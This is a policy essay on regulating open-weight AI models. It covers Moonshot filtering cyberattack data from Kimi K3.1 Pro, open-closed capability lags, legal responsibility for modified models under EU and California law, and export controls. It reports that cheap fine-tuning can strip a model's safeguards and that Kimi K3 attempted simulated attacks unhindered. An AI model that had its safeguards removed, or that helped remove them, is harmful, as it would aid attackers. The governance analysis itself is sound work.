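In October 2026, Moonshot tried removing dangerous material from the training data of a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian account of a Reuters story, the company took data related to cyberattacks out of the training text and reinforcement learning tasks, while trying to preserve the model's general programming skill. Moonshot said it wanted to avoid publishing weights more capable in cyberattacks than any available model.

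*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as published | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the published model kept about five-sixths of the improvement over Kimi K3. Much of hacking consists of reading code, finding mistakes and testing ideas, as good programmers also do. A developer that sells a model to programmers can remove most of its knowledge of virology, but not its ability to program.

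Moonshot met a modest version of its aim, since the published model scored below DeepSeek's. But that standard depends on what competitors do. If DeepSeek's next model scored 95%, Moonshot could publish one that scored 94% and still say it had not moved the limit.

The scores do not measure how hard it would be to restore the missing ability. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) infers that the model has the same base as Kimi K3. If so, an outsider would probably not have to repeat any pretraining to recover the lost 9.5 points, but would still need suitable tasks and enough computing power to train a model with nearly 3 trillion weights.

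The cuts may also make a model less useful to defenders. Moonshot argues that open-weight models let more organisations check their own software for flaws, but a model that is worse at exploiting flaws may be worse at showing which ones need fixing.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Someone who starts from published weights is a few months behind the best closed models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared each major open-weight model with the first publicly available closed model to match its score on a common index. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, 64 days after a closed model had reached the same score.

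That lag grows by one day each day until someone publishes a better open model, so by 3 December it was 93 days. Kimi K3.1 Pro then scored 337, compared with 368 for the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

Other measures give somewhat longer lags. Epoch AI found that the lag has averaged four months since January 2026 on an index that combines many benchmarks. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated a lag of about 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can complete. By that estimate, the best closed models could handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as those the best open models could.

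The measured lag between open and closed models also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on LessWrong, compared models on 17 benchmarks earlier in 2026. It found that open models lagged by four to six months on public benchmarks and by eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Developers of open models may be training towards the public tests, or the questions may have leaked into their training data.

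A model can also be much further behind in one ability than it is on average. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when Moonshot published its weights in July 2026. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by British and American government testers, found it significantly weaker than the best closed models at hacking. On 41 tasks involving flaws in the Chrome browser's code engine, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, while the strongest comparison models did so on an average of 20, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

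The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, which are on in the public versions. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. An ordinary criminal might therefore get more help from Kimi K3, even though it is the weaker model.

All of these comparisons use closed models that the public can buy, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

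### What outsiders still lack

Developers who start from published weights don't have to repeat the original pretraining, but producing the next, stronger base model still takes a frontier laboratory's resources. Cursor's new model, for instance, will use SpaceX's Colossus 2 data centre, which has computing power equivalent to a million Nvidia H100 chips.

Downstream developers also rarely get the training data. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full information about training data that the leading definition of open-source AI requires. *Deep Ignorance* repeated the training of its own models with some of the material left out. An outsider can add to one of the models Mozilla examined but cannot retrain it in this way.

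Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories could gain a further advantage by using reinforcement learning directly on how people respond to their models. A downstream developer with a popular product can also learn from its users. Cursor trained Kimi K2.5 on tasks modelled on real user sessions, which may be one reason it improved the model so much.

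## Whether the distinction survives open weights

Cursor built on Moonshot's release of Kimi K2.5 by training the model further. Cases like this support an argument that development and release cannot be regulated separately once a company publishes a model's weights. After publication, unknown people can develop the model further, and governments cannot regulate them all. A government that wants to control development must therefore control publication too.

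Publishing a model's weights lets anyone with a copy develop the model further. Governments may not lose control as a result, because they need to regulate only the people who could do something dangerous with the model, rather than everyone who has a copy.

Whether a government must also control publication depends on what its development rule is for. A duty to contain AI agents during tests protects outside companies whether or not the laboratory later publishes its weights. A ban on training models to build cyberattacks is more vulnerable, because if companies may publish models that are already excellent programmers, thousands of people could do the forbidden training in private.

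### Cheap changes and expensive ones

The most demanding training is still out of reach for most people who download a model. Training the K2 Team's model further on the scale of Composer 2.5 would take 10,000 chips five weeks. Few organisations can do that, and officials could find most of them, but nobody would notice a fine-tuning job of about 30 chip-hours.

The argument is therefore strong for abilities that a published model already has behind its safeguards or that a little extra training can add, but weak for those that take months of training on thousands of chips. A government could let companies publish a modest model and still regulate anyone who tried to turn it into a frontier model.

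But cost is only a rough guide to what an unknown developer can achieve. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), cites research on cheap ways to improve a finished model, such as teaching it to use a web browser or to choose the best of several answers. Most of these techniques raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

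### Hosting sites and computing providers

A government might not have to find every downstream developer if most of them depend on a few companies. It could require sites such as Hugging Face to remove dangerous models, which would make them harder to find and stop people from casually sharing versions without safeguards. But removing a file from a website does not delete copies people already have. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model only to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had put them on a public file-sharing network.

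Controls on hosting sites also do little to counter the argument, because they regulate publication. A government that relies on them to limit downstream development has accepted that it must regulate both development and release.

Controls on computing providers apply to development. SB 1047, a vetoed California bill, would have required operators of large computing clusters to check the identity of customers who rented a great deal of computing power (Zvi, *Guide to SB 1047*). Such a check might catch a customer who wanted 10,000 chips for five weeks. It would miss a 30-hour job, a company that owned its chips, and a customer who rented them in another country.

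### The added risk of one more release

Some defenders of open models think governments should judge each release only by the risk it adds. If criminals can already download an equally capable model, another one gives them little. Officials could then ignore most releases and examine only models more dangerous than anything already public. On this view, the fact that others can develop a released model further does not justify controlling releases in general.

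This rule is sensible for a single release, but small increases can accumulate, as OpenAI's researchers pointed out in their study of gpt-oss. It also lets the least cautious publisher set the standard for everyone. An American company could argue that publishing a model slightly weaker at hacking than DeepSeek's would add nothing, even if American officials would never have approved DeepSeek's release.

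To apply the rule properly, a company must also estimate how dangerous others could make its model. OpenAI did this by training a version of gpt-oss to be as dangerous as it could before publishing the model's weights. A strict test of added risk would require laboratories to develop harmful versions of their own models. Those versions would need protection from theft, so a rule about publication would create new work and new risks inside the laboratory.

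### Howard's case for regulating deployment

Howard accepts that nobody can control what happens to published weights, but concludes that legislators should regulate deployment rather than publication. Weights do nothing until someone builds a system that runs them. A developer can add safeguards to a system but cannot make them permanent in published weights, which others can retrain. A law that required proof of safety before publication would therefore ban the publication of any capable model.

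Howard's example is Qwen 2, a Chinese open-weight model whose developer had trained it to follow the Chinese government's line on sensitive subjects. Its answers said that Taiwan had never been a country and that China had no detention camps in Xinjiang. Another developer fine-tuned it for about 0.03% of its original training time to produce a version called Dolphin. Dolphin's answers described Taiwan as a sovereign state with a disputed status and reported the mass detention of Uyghurs. Western users would probably welcome the change and the Chinese government would not, but the original developer could not have prevented it.

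Deployed systems are easier to regulate. Officials can test how a system behaves, and its operator can monitor requests, keep a person in charge of important decisions and let people appeal. Howard would regulate any system whose models together used more than a set amount of training compute, counting all fine-tuning and merging. He also warns that a ban on publication would leave only a few large companies with the strongest models, push researchers out of California and make Americans depend on Chinese models.

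This approach would work reasonably well for a bank, a hospital or a company like Cursor, which regulators can identify and find, but it would do little about a criminal who runs GLM-5.3 on a rented server. Howard concedes that someone can always remove the safeguards from open-source software, and that regulation of this kind "can only define legal and illegal behaviors". Most criminal law has the same limit, but governments also restrict access to a few things, such as explosives, because punishing people after an attack is not enough.

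Whether published weights belong in that group depends on what the model can do. Howard was writing in June 2024, when the best open models were Llama 3 and Qwen 2. Two years later, GLM-5.3 could turn published browser fixes into working attacks. Weights are harmless until someone runs them, but so is a virus in a sealed vial, and governments still control who may have one.

Howard's claim that a safety requirement amounts to a ban on publication holds only if the law requires proof of safety. The final version of SB 1047 instead prohibited releases that carried an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A developer might meet that standard by filtering its training data, at least where the likely attackers have small budgets, so the standard would limit publication without ending it.

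### Whether publishing weights is speech

A US ban on publishing weights might conflict with the First Amendment. Howard raises this issue only by analogy, comparing AI models to the printing press, which the Church once tried to license, and to the internet, where the Supreme Court struck down broad limits on indecent material in *Reno v. ACLU* (1997). Americans have since relied on narrower laws, such as those on libel and children's privacy.

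Court cases about software are closer precedents. In the 1990s, the US government required a licence to export encryption programs, which could include posting them online. A federal appeals court held in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999) that source code was expression and that the licensing scheme was an unlawful restraint on speech, although it later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. Another appeals court agreed in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code. But in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. It accepted that code is speech but allowed the restriction because it targeted what the program did.

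Weights are harder to defend as speech than source code is. Programmers write source code partly for other programmers to read, but a training program produces weights, and nobody can read them as a message. A researcher could reply that scientists publish weights, like data, so that others can check their work. The government would probably rely on *Corley* and argue that it was restricting the model's abilities, not an idea.

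The form of the rule would also matter. Requiring a licence to publish weights would be much like the scheme in *Bernstein*. Requiring developers to test a model and report the results before publication would restrict publication less, though compulsory reports can also raise free-speech questions. A limit on training runs would not restrict publication. American legislators could therefore have a constitutional reason to regulate development even if publication worried them more.

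### Who is responsible for a modified model

If governments allow developers to publish model weights, they have to decide who is responsible when somebody modifies a model. The EU and California both base this on training compute, but they measure different things.

#### The European one-third rule

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) state that a downstream developer takes on a provider's duties under the AI Act only in exceptional circumstances, when a modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. That developer then has to document its own changes and new training data, but not the whole model.

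For the K2 Team's largest model, the threshold of a third of the pretraining compute is about 7 × 10²³ FLOP. To reach it, a downstream developer would have to train the model on roughly five trillion more tokens, at a cost of about $1.5 million. Continued pretraining on one trillion tokens would fall well short. Cursor's Composer 2 would be at about nine times its threshold, because Cursor added about three times the compute used to train the Kimi base.

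The guidelines treat the one-third figure as an indication of whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. If the original model has systemic risk, a modifier that exceeds the threshold takes on the stricter duties for such models.

When a downstream developer doesn't know how much compute the original developer used and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original model has systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ FLOP if it does not.

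Responsibility can also shift when no one modifies the model. If a developer clearly excludes the European market when it makes its model available elsewhere, a company that builds the model into a product for Europeans may become the model's provider. A developer could therefore use a licence to pass European duties on to its downstream customers.

#### SB 53 and another company's training run

California's SB 53 sets a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP for the total compute used in "the original training run" and in later changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". It is unclear whether the original run counts if a different company carried it out.

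The definitions reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) support both answers. The definition of a frontier model counts the original training run, and it does not require that the developer built the preceding model. But a frontier developer is a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold, which suggests that only the person's own computing power counts. The New York State Senate used almost the same wording in the RAISE Act, so that law has the same ambiguity.

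Commentators also disagree about whether a company that fine-tunes another company's model must count the original training run. *More on SB 53*, an essay written before the bill passed, concludes that companies that fine-tune other people's models have no duties under it. A reader asks in a comment why the original run should not count, given that the bill includes it. The law firm Davis Polk says both states' thresholds include original runs and later training applied to a preceding model, but doesn't address whether it matters who did the original run.

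Both readings lead to odd results. If another company's training run counts towards a developer's total, a hospital that spent $90 fine-tuning a model already above 10²⁶ FLOP could become a frontier developer. If it doesn't count, one company could train a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and another could add the same amount. The result would be a frontier model, at 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but neither company would be a frontier developer. The hospital example seems more absurd, which favours counting only a company's own computing power, but a court that cared most about the law's purpose might worry more about a frontier model with no frontier developer.

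#### Three modifications

The table shows how both laws apply to three modifications, assuming the modifier supplies its model commercially in California and the EU and knows how much compute the original developer used.

| Modification | Share of original compute | Is the modifier a provider in the EU? | Is it a frontier developer in California? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training added to a model that took 9 × 10²⁵ | 22% | No | Yes, if the original company's run counts (total 1.1 × 10²⁶); otherwise no |
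| 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP added to a model that took 3 × 10²⁵ | 50% | Yes, with the duties for systemic risk | No (total 4.5 × 10²⁵) |
| 10²¹ FLOP of fine-tuning that weakens the safeguards of a model that took 3 × 10²⁵ | 0.003% | No | No |

The company that modifies the 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP model has the least certain legal position. In California, it has a frontier developer's reporting duties if the original training run counts. In Europe, it has no provider's duties if it knows how much compute the original model used. But if the original developer kept that figure secret and the company could not estimate it, the threshold would fall to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the company would be a provider.

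The modifier of the 3 × 10²⁵ model used less computing power and produced a smaller model, but it has substantial duties in Europe, where the rules depend on how much a modifier changed the model. It has no duties under California's SB 53, which depends on how large the resulting model is.

Weakening the safeguards would cost about $2,000 at the rental prices used earlier and would take far too little compute to reach either threshold. The Commission could argue that removing safeguards significantly changes a model's systemic risk, but its own indicative figure is strong evidence against that. A law could address this by covering certain kinds of change. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of SB 1047, the bill's definition of "post-training modification" included removing safeguards against misuse, however little computing power that took.

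#### What the original developer still owes

SB 53 doesn't fill this gap by making the original developer responsible. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* contrasts it with SB 1047, which would have required developers to take steps against downstream misuse. *More on SB 53* warned that SB 53 might require an original developer to publish a new report each time someone else substantially modified its model. That reading seems unlikely because the duty arises when a developer deploys a model, but the legislature did not add the sentence the essay proposed to rule it out.

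*SB 53 FAQs*, a guide to an earlier draft of the bill, says that developers that publish weights were intended to assess and report risks like any other developer, but not to control copies they no longer held. This is fair to the developer, but if someone makes a cheap and harmful modification, that person may have no special duties and the original developer has no new ones.

SB 1047 would have divided responsibility for a fine-tuned model according to the scale of the fine-tuning. *SB 1047 Is Weakened* describes a draft that made the modifier responsible if the fine-tuning took more than 25% of the original compute. According to Zvi, a later version set the threshold at $10 million of spending and left the original developer responsible below it. Howard objected to the 25% rule because it would have made Qwen's developer answer for Dolphin, a fine-tuned version of Qwen that behaved in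 ways the developer had trained its own model to avoid. The rule would also have discouraged companies from publishing models, so the way a law assigns responsibility for development can also control release.

New York has also narrowed its rules. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that the original RAISE Act also covered models that developers trained on a frontier model's outputs, a technique called distillation. The amended act dropped that provision. A developer that distills a frontier model into a small one can now stay under the compute threshold, even if the small model copies much of the larger model's ability.

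### GovAI's options for downstream developers

Williams and colleagues set out three ways to deal with these modifications, which governments could combine.

| Option | Examples | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Regulate downstream developers | Registration, testing, updated documentation, new safeguards, incident reports | Many small companies would face costs; enforcement would be difficult; modifiers may know too little about the original model |
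| Regulate the original developers | Testing likely modifications, limiting fine-tuning, vetting customers, leaving a margin for added ability | Officials could not act directly against a risky modifier; developers might forbid too much; many of these duties are impractical for open models |
| Add no new regulation | Clearer liability law, voluntary guidance | Victims may struggle to prove fault, and courts act after the harm; developers can ignore guidance |

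So many people modify models that regulating them directly is difficult. Hugging Face already hosted more than 900,000 models when the paper appeared, many of them modified versions of others. Regulating the original developer is easier, but works mainly for hosted models, whose developers can still supervise their customers. If the duties apply only to the original developer, it could also evade them by setting up a subsidiary to do the training that the law forbids.

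Williams and colleagues recommend voluntary guidance first, then duties on original developers, including planning for modifications. They would regulate downstream developers only if serious harm continued. In 2025 they found surprisingly few verified cases in which a modification had caused harm, although it is difficult to prove that a modified model was responsible.

For later regulation, they sketch a test that would apply only to someone who modified an already regulated model. The modifier would have duties if it had knowingly weakened the safeguards significantly, or had other reasons to believe that the change could create an unacceptable risk. Such reasons might include a warning from the original developer, a large gain on tasks in a dangerous field, or heavy use of computing power. It would have to register, then show either that it had not raised the risk too much or that it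 had dealt with the danger.

This test would cover the $2,000 modification that both the EU and California miss, if the original model was regulated. A regulator could act against the many people who remove safeguards and publish the result under their own names, though criminals would not register. Like some reporting duties for laboratories, the test also gives modifiers a reason not to look for dangers.

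#### Drugs, aircraft, chemicals and food

GovAI's paper draws on other industries for ways to control changes to a product after its original maker has sold it. The maker of a generic drug must show that the drug is equivalent to the original. In Britain and the EU, a company must notify the regulator of minor changes to an approved medicine and get approval for major ones. Anyone who wants to modify a certified aircraft, for example by fitting new wing tips, must test how the change affects the whole aircraft and obtain a supplemental certificate.

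These systems suggest a sensible rule for AI, that larger changes should get more scrutiny and that the modified model should be tested as a whole. But they rely on control over the finished product. Inspectors can identify an aircraft by its registration number and check its papers when it lands at an airport, whereas a modified model can run on a private server without anyone outside knowing it exists.

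Under European rules, a company that sells ingredients for explosives must check that the buyer has a legitimate purpose and report suspicious purchases. A laboratory that hosts its model could vet its customers in a similar way, but a developer that publishes its weights could not, because it never learns who obtains them. A government that required buyer checks for AI would in practice be banning open publication.

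Some rules in food law would suit open weights better. Manufacturers of some additives must tell food companies how to use them safely, and European food businesses must record whom they bought each product from and which businesses they supplied. AI developers could likewise publish safe limits for modification, and a modifier could record which model it started from and what it changed. Cursor's customers would have learned at once from such a record that Composer 2 came from Kimi K2.5. These records would help officials trace a flaw through the models that inherited it, though they would not stop a dangerous modification.

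### What openness rules do to developers

Governments can also encourage publication. The European Commission exempts most open-source models from some documentation duties, but not those with systemic risk. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) uses game theory to study how such rules affect the company that makes a general model and a specialist that fine-tunes it.

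In their model, the regulator sets a required level of openness, θ, between 0 and 1, and a cost, p, for any company that stays below it. The original developer and the specialist bargain over how to divide revenue. The developer then chooses how open to make the AI model, and the specialist decides how much to improve it. Greater openness makes improvement cheaper for the specialist but reduces what the developer can charge.

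The original developer is indifferent between staying closed and meeting the requirement when

p = θ(δα₁ + α₀ − εα₁ − cα₁).

Here α₀ is the model's performance before fine-tuning, α₁ is its performance afterwards, and revenue equals α₁. The developer gives up its share of the revenue, δα₁, and bears the cost of preparing an open release, α₀. It gains reputation, εα₁, and saves hosting costs, cα₁. If the penalty p is lower than the right-hand side, the developer stays closed and pays the penalty. With the other values fixed, doubling the required openness doubles the penalty needed to make the developer comply.

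Qiu and colleagues found that the results depend heavily on how good the model is at the start. With a weak model (starting performance 0.1), some openness rules left both the original developer and the specialist better off because the specialist improved the model much more. With a strong model (starting performance 1), a rule could still encourage the specialist, but at the original developer's expense. If the required openness was too high relative to the penalty, the developer kept the model closed and paid the penalty, so the rule didn't make the model any more open. If the required openness and the penalty were both too high, the developer withdrew the model.

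This is a theoretical result with two companies and simple cost formulas, so it can't predict what Moonshot or Meta would do. It does show how a rule about release can change the amount of downstream development without regulating the downstream developer. But the theoretical model assumes that more openness and better performance are good in general, and it leaves out safety risks. Publication would lower costs both for a specialist improving a medical model and for a criminal improving a hacking model.

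### Export controls

Export controls are a severe test of the distinction because publishing a file online makes it available in every country at once. The United States and China have dealt with this differently.

In January 2025, the US Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which controlled exports of advanced chips and some model weights. Exporters needed a licence to send many foreign recipients the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule did not control published weights, because officials judged that their benefits outweighed their risks at the time. It also exempted closed models less capable than the best open one, on the reasoning that exporting them would add little risk beyond that of models already public. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the framework.

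Under the exemption, a company that wanted to send a controlled model to one customer in India would have needed a licence, but could have avoided the requirement by publishing the weights for everyone. A company that makes money from a closed model would rarely do this, so the loophole may have mattered little in practice. Still, the rule was stricter about private transfers, where the developer knew who would receive the weights, than about publication.

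China proposed controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not foreigners' access through websites, apps or APIs. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. New open-source exports would go through a simplified licensing process.

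Both governments exempt models that are already public, since controlling them would achieve little. They differ on restricted models that a company has not yet published. The American framework stopped controlling a model's weights once they were published. Under the Chinese draft, a company would apparently need a licence to publish a restricted model, although this licence would be easier to get than one for other exports. Chinese officials could therefore refuse before the weights spread, after which a refusal would have little effect.

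The draft may change, and companies do not yet know how strictly officials would apply it. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect. Moonshot still published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights less than three weeks after the proposal. If officials later refuse licences for models with strong hacking abilities, Chinese laboratories that want to publish will have to consider the licence when they choose their training data.
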